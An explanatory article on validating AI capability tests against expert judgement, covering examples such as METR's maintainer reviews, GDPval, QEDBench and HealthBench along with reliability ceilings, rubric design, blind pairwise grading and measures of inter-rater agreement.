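# Validating AI capability tests against expert judgement of model outputs, up to the strongest systems

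## What it means to validate a test against expert judgement

Researchers, companies and governments measure what AI systems can do mainly with tests that a computer scores. Validating such a test against expert judgement means having qualified people judge the same work and comparing their verdicts with the scores. This comparison is useful because a score does not always reflect the quality of the work.

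METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared software tests with manual review in its *Research Update* (2025). Its staff gave an AI agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a task from stdlib, a large open-source library for JavaScript. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while counting characters as a reader sees them, so that a family emoji, which a computer stores as several joined symbols, counts as one. The human solution came with 26 test cases covering ten kinds of input. The agent never saw these tests, but its code passed all of them. METR's reviewers agreed that the core logic worked just as the human version did. They would still have rejected the proposed changes because they lacked adequate tests of their own, the documentation fell short of the project's standards, the formatting had faults, and the code was wordy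 and did not use a function that the library already had. The reviewers estimated that fixing these problems would take fifteen minutes.

Those reviewers did not maintain stdlib, so their refusal was an informed guess about what its maintainers would do. METR (2026) later asked maintainers of other projects to review agent-written patches to those projects that had passed the tests. The maintainers rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions.

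### Why a score needs something outside itself

The patches in that second study came from SWE-bench Verified, a typical capability test. It has a fixed set of tasks (500 real issues from open-source projects) and a scoring rule (the patch must pass the software tests for that issue). This produces an automatic score, meaning one that needs no human grader. Other automatic scores usually come from an answer key or a model judge, which is an AI model that grades AI outputs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from conferences between 2018 and 2024. Scoring relied at least partly on exact matches with a key in 81.3% of them, on a model judge in 17.1% and on human ratings in 13.0%. Only 1.8% used human ratings alone.

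A scoring rule covers only what its author could write down. Software tests can check what a function returns, but it is hard to write one that checks whether the documentation is clear. Running the test again won't expose this gap, because every run applies the same rule. To find out whether the score means "good patch" or only "patch that returns the right strings", an evaluator needs a second measure from outside the test, called a criterion. Here the criterion is a set of expert verdicts, each a qualified person's recorded judgement of one output.

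Validating a test against expert judgement need not be circular, even though experts make mistakes. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement with AI, argues that human judgements are useful to the extent that other people can audit how they apply the criterion, and that using them doesn't imply humans are generally more accurate than machines. When a test score and an expert's verdict disagree, either may be wrong, or the definition of what they were meant to measure may be vague. In the stdlib case, reviewers recorded separate judgements on function, tests, documentation, formatting and code quality, so METR learned much more about the source of the disagreement than it would have from a bare "reject".

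### What experts do, and what their verdicts can validate

The phrase "validated by experts" can refer to four jobs. Experts write tasks and answer keys, as they did for GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. They also take tests, to provide a human baseline for a system's score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) treats the gap between experts and non-experts on GPQA as a sign that the test assesses specialised knowledge. Experts also grade outputs, as METR's maintainers did. Finally, they check other graders by grading a sample that a model judge or a set of software tests has also graded. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls for this check on a representative sample wherever scoring is automatic.

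Validation here means grading AI systems' outputs and checking the graders. One professor can write a question and another can fail to answer it without either seeing an AI system's answer, so those steps alone don't count as validation in this sense.

Expert verdicts can validate an answer key, a grader or a whole test, but validating one of these doesn't validate the others.

To validate an answer key, an expert works through the task, compares the result with the recorded answer, and asks whether the question has only one right answer. Another stdlib task in METR's material allowed more than one defensible answer. The agent's function returned the list it had worked on, while the human version returned nothing. The instructions didn't specify what to return, and the tests didn't check it. If they had, a defensible patch would have failed.

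To validate a grader, evaluators have experts independently grade a sample of outputs, then count where the grader and the experts disagree. The grader can pass a wrong output (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). In a discussion of flawed coding tests, OpenAI attributes some overly strict grading to the fact that developers wrote the tests to check one specific change, so the tests can fail a different solution that would do equally well. Which disagreements count as errors depends on the standard, which the evaluator has to fix beforehand. For example, the software tests' passing the emoji patch was a false acceptance if the standard is fitness to merge, but not if it is correct function.

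A test is valid as a ranking if it orders systems as experts would. The order can be right even when the scores are wrong, as when a grader gives every system twenty points too many. A grader that makes few errors can still produce the wrong order if most of those errors favour one system's habits. METR's study with maintainers offers a real but shaky example. It converted the software test results and the maintainers' judgements into time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first either way, with about 50 minutes under the tests and 8 under the maintainers. GPT-5 came second of five under the tests, with 39 minutes, but fell to 2 minutes under the maintainers, level with the oldest model in the set. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because the tasks span a narrow range of lengths,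 so GPT-5's drop justifies little more than a closer look at its patches.

### Validity, and the ceiling that reliability puts on it

Criterion validity is the degree to which a score agrees with, or predicts, an outside measure that people already have reason to trust. Test theorists call it concurrent validity when the two measurements are taken at the same time and under the same conditions, and predictive validity when the outside measure comes later. Most expert grading of AI outputs gives concurrent evidence. For example, a maintainer's review of a patch this week doesn't show whether the patch will still seem like a good idea in a year.

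Construct validity is the bigger claim that a test measures the abstract ability in its title, such as "reasoning" or "software engineering". Nobody can observe such an ability directly, so the evidence has to be indirect. Scores should correlate with scores on other tests of the same ability, but not with scores on tests of unrelated abilities. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a framework for judging automatic measures of generated text, assigns concurrent validity to cases where a validated criterion exists and construct validity to cases where none does.

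Expert verdicts fit this division a little awkwardly. They can be observed and counted like any criterion, but people usually want them to stand for something larger. If a test's results match the judgements of the maintainers of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, that is good evidence about patches to scikit-learn but weaker evidence that a high-scoring system is a competent engineer. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured, and they quote a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." By that standard, much of the field has little evidence for its claims. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest arguments as evidence,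 such as the use of real-world tasks.

Reliability is separate from validity, and it comes first. A measurement is reliable if the same procedure, applied again to the same thing, gives the same result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random can't be right in any useful sense. The chapter defines reliability as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the systems. A value of 1 means no noise, and 0 means only noise.

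Noise limits a test's validity, measured as its correlation with expert verdicts. Suppose each observed score is a true value plus a random error, and the test's errors are uncorrelated with the experts' errors. The errors then widen the spread of both measures without adding to their covariance. If the test has reliability ρ₁ and the expert verdicts have reliability ρ₂, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by √(ρ₁ × ρ₂). It can't exceed that square root, even if the true values correlate perfectly.

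Suppose the test has a reliability of 0.9 and the experts' ratings have a reliability of 0.6. The ceiling on the correlation between them is √(0.9 × 0.6), or about 0.73. An evaluator who finds a correlation of 0.70 could dismiss the test as mediocre, even though the experts' inconsistency keeps the correlation from going much higher. Qualified judges are often only modestly consistent. When Bean and colleagues had 46 papers coded twice, their expert reviewers' average chance-corrected agreement (agreement beyond what guessing would produce) was only 0.52.

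The formula holds only if the errors are unrelated. If the experts and a model judge both overrate long answers, this shared bias will raise their correlation and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

### The same data, with two answers

In this hypothetical example, four systems each attempt the same 100 tasks. Software tests score every output, and experts accept or reject each one.

| System | Automatic score | Outputs the experts accept |
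|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 66% |
| B | 86% | 69% |
| C | 61% | 45% |
| D | 34% | 22% |

Over the whole range, the test agrees closely with the experts. The correlation between their scores is above 0.99, and they put five of the six pairs of systems in the same order. Someone choosing between B and D can rely on the test. But its scores are 12 to 22 points higher than the experts' for every system, so 88% is not a reliable estimate of the share of A's work that is fit to use.

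The test puts A two points ahead of B, while the experts put B three points ahead of A. This disagreement doesn't show that the test ranks the top two systems wrongly. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two expert figures (the typical size of the error due to which tasks happened to be in the set) is about 6.6 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. For the two automatic scores, it is nearly 5 points. Both gaps are well below these standard errors, so another hundred tasks might reverse either order.

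The correlation doesn't help us compare A and B. It is high because D is far below the rest and C is in between, and differences that large show up easily on both measures. Without C and D, the coefficient drops to exactly −1, but this is little evidence against the test, because any two systems with different scores give either +1 or −1. The drop is an extreme case of range restriction, the loss of reliability or correlation that comes from comparing only similar systems. A published correlation between a test and expert verdicts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which systems were compared. Error bars would help, but only 16.0% of the papers in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

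### Why the top of the range is hard

The strongest systems tend to be like A and B, with scores close to each other and often close to the maximum. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a test can have high overall reliability and still be unreliable for these systems, because once they can solve every task, their scores barely differ. Tests can approach that state quickly. In METR's study of March 2026, a model from mid-2024 produced patches that passed the software tests on 30 of 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a model from late 2025 did so on 63. Harder tasks, more tasks and more graders are known remedies for this crowding, though they all cost money.

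A second difficulty, however close the systems are, is that the work may exceed what the graders can check, or what they do check in practice. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' attempts to make software faster, measured 30 fixes that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement by the study's standard, while nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Tests accompanied 28 of the fixes, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they were no evidence of improvement. The maintainers were qualified, and a measurement they could re-run would have given them the evidence they lacked. An expert judging a long proof or unfamiliar science may have no such measurement to ask for.

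Adding graders does little to fix this second problem if they all share the blind spot. Crowding shows up in the data as wide error bars and split panels, but an error that every expert misses produces no disagreement. A panel that misses the error entirely will therefore look more reliable than one in which half the members catch it.

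## Choosing the experts and collecting their verdicts

A panel can catch only the errors that some of its members know how to look for, so the choice of members limits what their verdicts can show. OpenAI screened experts carefully for GDPval, a test made from real work products in 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report in *GDPval* that experts needed at least four years in their occupation, and averaged 14. They also needed a CV showing recognition, promotion and management duties, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz.

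OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks for the full set. It brought in additional experts from the relevant occupations to do the grading, and the paper gives no acceptance rate for them.

Three other tests show how practice varies. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had mathematicians grade AI-written proofs at university level. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had business professionals grade AI models' advice on European business decisions. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes APEX, a test the company Mercor built from tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and medicine.

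| Test | Experts | Background | Screening | Recruited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | At least 5 per occupation | 4 years or more in the occupation, 14 on average | CV, video interview, background check, training, quiz | Write tasks; additional experts graded |
| QEDBench | 48 | PhD, PhD candidacy or PhD-level coursework | Match between the problem and the grader's own publication field | Grade proofs and refine rubrics |
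| EuroExec | 47 | First-hand European business experience in one of four domains | CV, one-to-one interview | Write questions and grade answers |
| APEX | 137 | Over 7 years in industry on average | Interview of 30 to 45 minutes, then a paid test of 1 to 2 hours | Write tasks and rubrics; a model graded |

QEDBench's rule of matching graders to their own fields has some experimental support. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a study of Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers. Teachers at a technical training institution beat their students on technical items, but this advantage didn't carry over to general knowledge, where the two groups did not differ significantly. Strict matching leaves fewer eligible graders for each problem, and QEDBench used two per problem only "whenever possible".

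### Credentials and skill at judging

Most of this screening checks whether a person can do the work. Judging someone else's work is a related skill that even experienced people may lack. Even APEX's paid test, the most practical screening step in the table, tested how well candidates wrote prompts and rubrics, because a model would do the grading.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for someone to learn its patterns, and the expert must have learned them through long practice with feedback. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) pairs this with a similar conclusion from James Shanteau in 1992: experts are most competent where they can break a problem into parts, compare the result with a verifiable standard and get regular feedback.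 Expertise tends to fail in long-range political prediction, which lacks these properties.

By these conditions, some graders deserve more trust than others with equally good CVs. A maintainer who merges a bad patch will often hear about it from users, but a consultant who approves a weak strategy memo may never find out, because too many other things affect whether the strategy works. AI outputs are harder for both to judge because their experience comes from human work. If colleagues' well-organised reports have usually contained careful analysis, an experienced reader will reasonably take good organisation as a sign of it. An AI system can produce a well-organised report without careful analysis, and the reader needs new feedback to learn how often that happens.

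One response is to test candidates' judging directly before they join the panel. Forum AI, the company where Goldfarb and several of his co-authors work, gives candidates exercises on cases it has already scored and on ambiguous ones. It assesses how thorough and disciplined their reasoning is, and doesn't require their answers to match its own.

Another response needs no known answers at all. The psychologists Weiss and Shanteau, in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003), argued that anyone who judges expertly must do two things: give different verdicts on different cases, and give similar verdicts on similar ones. They combined the two in the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS:

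CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

Variances are a convenient way to measure both parts. Suppose two judges grade four outputs from 0 to 10, then grade them again some weeks later without seeing their earlier grades.

| Output | Judge A's two grades | Judge B's two grades |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 4, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 7, 5 |
| 3 | 6, 7 | 6, 8 |
| 4 | 9, 8 | 9, 7 |

Judge A's average grades are 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, which have a variance of 6.67. A's two grades for each output differ by one point, so the variance within outputs is 0.5. A's index is 6.67 ÷ 0.5, or about 13.3. Judge B's average grades are 5, 6, 7 and 8, which have a variance of 1.67. B's two grades for each output differ by two points, so the variance within outputs is 2, and B's index is 1.67 ÷ 2, or about 0.83.

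Judge B is still useful, because B's average scores put the four outputs in the same order as A's. But B's scores gave that order only when both readings were averaged, whereas either of A's readings would have been enough. An evaluator who has only judges like B needs several readings of every output.

A judge can score well on the index and still be consistently wrong. Someone who graded purely by length would give different grades to different outputs and the same grade to the same output every time, so their inconsistency would be zero and their index infinite. *Criteria for performance evaluation* points out that judges can also trade discrimination against consistency. For example, someone who gives everything a 7 is perfectly consistent but doesn't discriminate at all. The index also depends on which outputs are graded. On four outputs of nearly equal quality, even Judge A's index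 would probably fall sharply, for the same reason that correlations fall when only similar systems are compared.

Evidence on whether the CWS index identifies experts is mixed. Weiss and Shanteau demonstrated it on two studies in which it separated experts from non-experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. CWS scores did not differ significantly between the groups and were unrelated to flight experience. The index may have missed a real difference, or flying may not teach people to rate weather risk on paper, in which case the credential was misleading. The scores alone can't show which explanation is correct, so CWS is better for spotting erratic graders than for certifying consistent ones as experts.

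### Does qualified judgement run out?

If judging well is rarer than having the right job title, harder tests could exhaust the supply of people fit to build and grade them. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make a formal argument along these lines. They treat a test score as true quality plus systematic bias plus noise, and divide the noise by a quantity *B*, the validity of the test. *B* is a weighted sum of how well each item separates the best systems:

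discriminating power of an item = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is the item's exposure through leaks into training data or developers' tuning to the test. The function φ peaks at zero, so an item discriminates best when it is about as hard as the best systems can manage. Items that all of these systems solve or all of them fail contribute almost nothing. As c rises, items that used to discriminate well become too easy and need harder replacements.

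Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises faster and faster as the item gets harder, because few people know a field deeply, understand how AI systems fail, and can design a test question. They call these people the "evaluative 1%" and say that ten thousand evaluators with less expertise can't replace a hundred of them.

The first half of Esposito and Zhang's argument describes well how tests wear out. The second half is weaker because the model assumes accelerating cost, so the conclusion that replacement costs will accelerate mostly restates that assumption. The supporting data cover over a thousand professionals and come from micro1, a company that recruits them for AI training and evaluation. After adjusting for field, credentials and experience, the pay premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.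 That supports the modest claim that harder judgement costs more, but a snapshot from one platform can't show that costs speed up as AI improves. The wage analysis also comes from the authors' own manuscript, which is still in preparation. The notice for their paper on micro1's website lists Esposito as the company's chief economist, and a company that supplies expert evaluators benefits if people think they are scarce.

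Independent evidence is partly favourable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that scores were bunched so closely that the test no longer separated the best systems. Expert curation affected how well tests resisted saturation, which fits the idea that expert labour makes tests last longer. Keeping the test data private made no such difference, which counts against the view that exposure is a main cause of decay.

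The argument also concerns people who write hard items, whereas validation needs people who grade outputs. An item needs writing once. Grading starts again with every new system. EuroExec's experts spent about five hours on the six responses to each question, and with 413 questions and two graders for each, that comes to more than 4,000 hours for a single round. Arnal and colleagues concede that adding newer models will get harder as they lose access to the same experts' time. Here the shortage is one of hours and continuity, and it could arise with quite ordinary professionals. (EuroExec paid its experts a stipend based on early-career salaries, hardly the price of an elite 1%.)

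Higher pay can also ease some shortages of experts. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* accepts that tests are becoming more expensive to make but thinks this is tolerable as long as people care enough about the answers, since developers' spending on computing is rising too. That seems right about the expense, but more money doesn't help when only a handful of people understand a problem, because training another specialist takes time.

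### Conflicts of interest, and graders with AI help

The organisation that hires and pays the experts is often the one whose product they will grade. OpenAI recruited GDPval's experts and tested its own models against competitors' models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 got the top score, which at least rules out crude favouritism. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own models, however careful the method, and call for independent panels. They have a financial interest too, since Forum AI builds evaluations of that kind.

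Conflicts of interest are clearest when one person has several roles. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of an automatic grader for the psychological safety of chatbots, the only expert grader was the lab's psychologist, who had also helped design the grading instrument. The paper discloses this and describes the psychologist's 201 graded turns as a reference with documented biases, not ground truth. An outsider can learn little from agreement between the psychologist and the instrument, because both reflect the same person's idea of safety.

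EuroExec has a subtler version of the problem. The people who wrote its questions also wrote a checklist for each one, then revised the question, the checklist or both until an AI model's answers met at most 60% of the checklist, which took around 30 attempts on average. For 33 questions, the writers also produced ideal answers, which other experts graded blind alongside the models' answers. Knowing the checklist gave the writers a large advantage in satisfying it, so the comparison between humans and models on those questions partly measures that advantage. Having a different professional write each answer from the question alone would fix this.

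Graders can also lose their independence by using AI. If an expert asks a chatbot whether a long proof is correct, the recorded verdict may be the chatbot's. A model judge would then be compared with another model, and errors the two share would look like agreement with the expert. Nobody can detect this from a grade alone. QEDBench asks its graders for a written justification and a copy of the proof with the errors marked, so a second mathematician can at least examine the reasoning.

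People often use AI openly at an earlier stage, to help write the grading standard. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted QEDBench's rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and human experts then revised them to match their own standards. Both models also served as judges in the study, and Gemini was one of the systems whose proofs the humans graded. The human revision is a safeguard, but people who edit a draft tend to keep its structure. If the draft omits a kind of error, the expert has to think of it unaided.

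### Rubric points

Experts can express a verdict in several forms, and a fixed form has advantages over an open question such as "is this good?" Goldfarb and colleagues cite research going back to Meehl in 1954, in which simple mechanical rules often beat unstructured clinical judgement, as a reason to turn expertise into explicit procedures. The most explicit form is the rubric, a written list of points that an output must meet, often with a weight for each. The grader checks one output against the list and records whether it meets each point. The score is the weight of the points met divided by the total weight.

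In the grading data for HealthBench, a test of AI answers about health, each case combines a prompt, a model's answer and one criterion, and physicians judge whether the answer meets that criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), the data contain 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, with 34 criteria and usually two physicians per case. A physician can therefore record that an answer tells the patient to seek emergency care without judging the answer as a whole.

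*EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists developed with specialists to score 11 long writing tasks, such as summarising a legal case or writing a clinical note. Checklists average between 5 and 41 items, depending on the task. Writing a good one takes time, and the one for legal case summaries took over ten hours of expert effort. To score an AI system's output, one model extracts the information on each checklist item, such as the legal basis of the claim or the remedy the plaintiff wants. Another model then compares this, item by item, with the corresponding content from a human-written reference text.

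That comparison runs in both directions. Suppose the reference gives the cause of action as breach of contract, and the output gives it as breach of contract and fraud. The item counts towards recall because the output contains everything in the reference, but it doesn't count towards precision because the output adds a claim that the reference lacks. If 70% of items pass on recall and 50% on precision, the combined score, called F1, is 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5), or about 58%. Every item counts equally, so an invented fraud claim lowers the score no more than an error in a minor procedural detail.

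Physicians have tried other ways of writing the list. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, combines criteria that physicians write for each case with criteria from a shared bank of 73, which cover matters such as safety and communication. More complex cases rely more on the case-specific criteria. In *ClinAlign* (2026), three physicians first say which of two answers they prefer. GPT-5.1 then drafts rubric items that fit the majority's preference, one physician revises them, and a second has to agree to the result. The 7,034 rubrics needed an average of only 1.34 rounds of revision and review, which could mean either that the drafts were good or that the reviewers were easily satisfied. The three physicians had agreed unanimously on 55.2% of the answer pairs, so the rubrics for the rest reflect a two-to-one vote and leave out the dissenting physician's reasons.

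Rubrics can also count one mistake many times. One APEX banking task involves calculating returns under two scenarios for selling a company, and each of its ten criteria requires a final figure within a narrow range, such as an annual return between 29.49% and 30.09%. A system that overlooks the instruction to raise payroll growth from 5% to 7% could miss many of those figures even if every later step is correct. A human reader would see one error, but the rubric score might be close to that of a system that can't do the task at all.

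Finally, in APEX and ExpertLongBench, experts write the grading criteria, but models judge whether an output meets them. Using an expert's rubric is not the same as having an expert's verdict, so such a test still needs the check described earlier, in which experts grade a sample of the same outputs themselves.

### Blind pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison does not require written criteria for a good output. An expert sees two unlabelled outputs for the same task and says which is better, or calls a tie. GDPval is the fullest example.

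Each GDPval task starts from a request that a professional handles at work, often with reference files, and includes the professional's own finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a design file. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and each went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI graded models on a published subset of 220, with five tasks per occupation. A grader from the relevant occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranked the deliverables and wrote a detailed justification. In each comparison with the human deliverable, a model scores 1 if the grader prefers its work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's.

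OpenAI ran each model three times on every task and had three graders judge each result, which makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly a working year of expert time. Graders who were new to a task took 109 minutes on average, just over a quarter of the roughly 404 minutes that the experts estimated a professional needs to do the task.

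The nine comparisons for a task are not independent, because if the human deliverable is poor, the model will tend to win all nine. Uncertainty about a model's overall result therefore depends more on the number of tasks (220) than on the number of comparisons (1,980).

The way a test counts ties can change its headline result. Suppose a model wins three of nine comparisons, ties two and loses four. Its win rate is 33% if only wins count, 44% if a tie counts as half a win, and 56% if ties count as wins. GDPval's best-known result, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, counts ties as wins, so it is the share of comparisons in which experts judged the model's work as good as the human's or better. EuroExec also reports a "win rate", but defines it as the share of questions on which experts ranked a model first among all the responses. With six models, chance alone would give about 17%, so the two tests'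 figures aren't comparable.

Pairwise comparison doesn't record how much better one deliverable is than the other. A narrow loss and a dangerous error both count as 0, and a win over a bad human deliverable counts the same as a win over a good one. Patwardhan and colleagues recovered some of this information for GPT-5 by asking more experts to rate the deliverables that had lost. The experts rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% as catastrophic. In another 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. Most of the rest were rated "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could have used the work even though the human's was better. An employer deciding whether to use the system would want these figures at least as much as the win rate.

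The method has one advantage for strong systems. A rubric score can't exceed 100%, but evaluators can keep comparing outputs by replacing the human deliverable with a better one or with another model's output.

### Editorial grades

A third form is a single overall grade, like one from a teacher or an editor. The expert sees one output, usually with a description of what each grade means, and weighs its merits and faults together. QEDBench's graders choose among 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A grade of 0.25 means a fundamental logical failure, while 0.9 means a sound proof with small gaps in its exposition. Two experts grade each problem where possible, and a third settles disagreements. Graders must give full credit for a valid proof even if it takes a different approach from the reference solution, which is rarely possible with software tests and answer keys.

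QEDBench reports both the average grade and the pass rate, which is the share of proofs graded 0.9 or higher. The two measures can rank systems differently. A system with grades of 1 and 0.25 on two problems has an average of 0.625 and a pass rate of 50%, while a system with 0.75 on both has an average of 0.75 and a pass rate of zero. The second system may be better for a student learning from the proofs, but it is no use to anyone who needs a correct proof.

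The average also assumes that the grades are evenly spaced. Nobody has shown that the step from 0.25 to 0.5 is worth as much as the step from 0.5 to 0.75, and a different spacing could change the order of two systems with close scores. QEDBench's average also includes zeros that no expert gave, because the study automatically assigned 0 when a model returned no valid proof after three retries. Counting these zeros is a fair way to measure whether a system returns a valid proof, but a poor way to measure how mathematicians rate its proofs.

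A grade also doesn't show why the expert gave it. Two experts can both write 0.75, one because of an unproved lemma and the other because of a muddled definition, and the data will show perfect agreement. EuroExec reduces this problem by asking for grades from 1 to 5 on five separate qualities, including reasoning and communication, alongside the checklist and a ranking of all the answers. It counts a question as solved if the mean grade is at least 3 and the answer fulfils at least 60% of the checklist. An evaluator can then see whether an answer failed because of low grades or missing content, though this procedure takes those five hours per question.

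### Accept or reject

The simplest verdict is to accept a submission or send it back, as METR's maintainers did with patches. The expert sees the submission much as it would arrive in ordinary work, and the score is the share accepted. Referees also gave this kind of verdict on submissions to First Proof, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* recommends relying on practices in which humans already judge one another's work. Evaluators could test, for example, whether an AI system can win a best-paper award at a conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. These practices have established standards that people outside AI care about. AI evaluators have already borrowed the grading of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which its organisers had refined over decades. Borrowing also eases the shortage of experts, since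 editors and judges already read submissions, but only while AI submissions are a small share of the total. An editor with ten times as many manuscripts will read each one less carefully, and the verdicts will become less reliable just as evaluators come to depend on them.

Unless reviewers record their reasons, a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a patch that needs fifteen minutes of tidying from one that corrupts data. The institution also sets the threshold for acceptance, which can depend on more than the quality of the work. A journal may turn down a correct article because it published something similar last year, and a contest has one winner however many good entries it receives. A system's acceptance rate could therefore fall from one year to the next even though its work improved, if the other submissions improved more.

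### When graders can tell whose work it is

Experts who know who produced an output may grade the producer instead of the output, whatever form their verdicts take. Research on wine gives some reason to worry about this. *A recommender network perspective on the informational value of critics and crowds* (2024) found that renowned critics agreed closely with one another, but it notes that their early ratings of new vintages aren't blind and that the critics may share the same ideas of what a good wine is. Critics who see the label can also agree because they all know the producer, and earlier studies had raised doubts about whether expert judges can tell wines apart in blind tastings.

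Removing labels from AI outputs is easier than removing stylistic clues to their source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the file names but did not change the content, and they warn that graders may still have recognised the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Shuffling the answers, as EuroExec did, prevents graders from learning that the third response is always from the same model, but it doesn't prevent them from recognising a model from the response itself.

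GDPval's graders may also have been able to tell which deliverable was the human's, particularly with weaker models, whose work the paper describes as easier to distinguish. A grader who dislikes AI, or is curious about it, could then shift the win rate without any change in quality. Evaluators could test for this by asking graders, after each verdict, to guess which deliverable came from a person. If the win rate was about the same whether or not graders guessed correctly, recognition probably had little effect.

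Formatting is harder to classify as a bias. OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect the layout. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and reduced the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Experts' preference for GPT-5's work rose by 5 percentage points. Layout may not account for the whole gain, because the prompt also asked the model to check correctness and avoid wordiness.

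For a slide deck, some of that gain is deserved, because a client will reject slides with the text cut off. But a preference for clean layout does harm if it leads a grader to trust a wrong number. GDPval's written justifications suggest that both appearance and accuracy influenced the results, with Claude Opus 4.1 doing especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. A single win rate combines the two using whatever weights the graders happened to give them. To measure how much weight formatting gets, an evaluator could take one deliverable, improve only its formatting, and send the two versions to different experts to compare with the same human work.

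## How far experts agree with one another

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any grader can match their verdicts. If one expert accepts a patch and another rejects it, a model judge has to disagree with one of them. A claim like "the judge agrees with experts 66% of the time" therefore means little until someone has measured how often the experts agree with one another.

### Four measures of agreement

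Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict, is easy to understand but can be high largely by chance. Suppose two experts grade 100 outputs. They both pass 70, both fail 10, and each passes 10 that the other fails, so they agree on 80%. But each expert passes 80% of the outputs, and two graders passing outputs at random at that rate would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

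Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement by dividing the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that gives (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each expert had passed half the outputs, chance would have produced 50% agreement, and the same 80% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

| Measure | Formula | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
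| Raw agreement | pₒ = matching verdicts ÷ all pairs of verdicts | How often two graders give the same verdict |
| Cohen's kappa | κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) | How much of the possible agreement beyond chance two graders achieved |
| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ | How far the graders' disagreement falls below what chance would produce |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | σ²(outputs) ÷ [σ²(outputs) + σ²(graders) + σ²(error)] | How much of the variance in grades comes from real differences between outputs |

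In the kappa formula, pₑ is the agreement two graders would reach by giving verdicts at random at their usual rates. In the alpha formula, Dₒ is the average distance between the verdicts graders gave to the same output, and Dₑ is the average distance expected by chance. The evaluator chooses how to measure distance, so alpha can treat similar verdicts as a smaller disagreement than opposite ones. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that alpha also works with any number of graders and with missing grades, while Cohen's kappa needs two graders and a complete set of grades.

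The ICC is for numerical grades. The version in the table counts a difference in strictness between graders as disagreement, because σ²(graders) is in the denominator. Other versions leave that term out and measure only whether the graders put the outputs in the same order. For kappa, alpha and the ICC, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All three can be negative.

### What GDPval's 71% is worth

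GDPval's graders score an AI system's output 1 if it beats the professional's, 0.5 if it ties and 0 if it loses. Patwardhan and colleagues define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, averaged over the outputs, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. The experts' average agreement with one another was 70.8%. A model judge built on GPT-5 averaged 65.7% agreement with the experts, so on this measure it seems nearly as good as a second expert.

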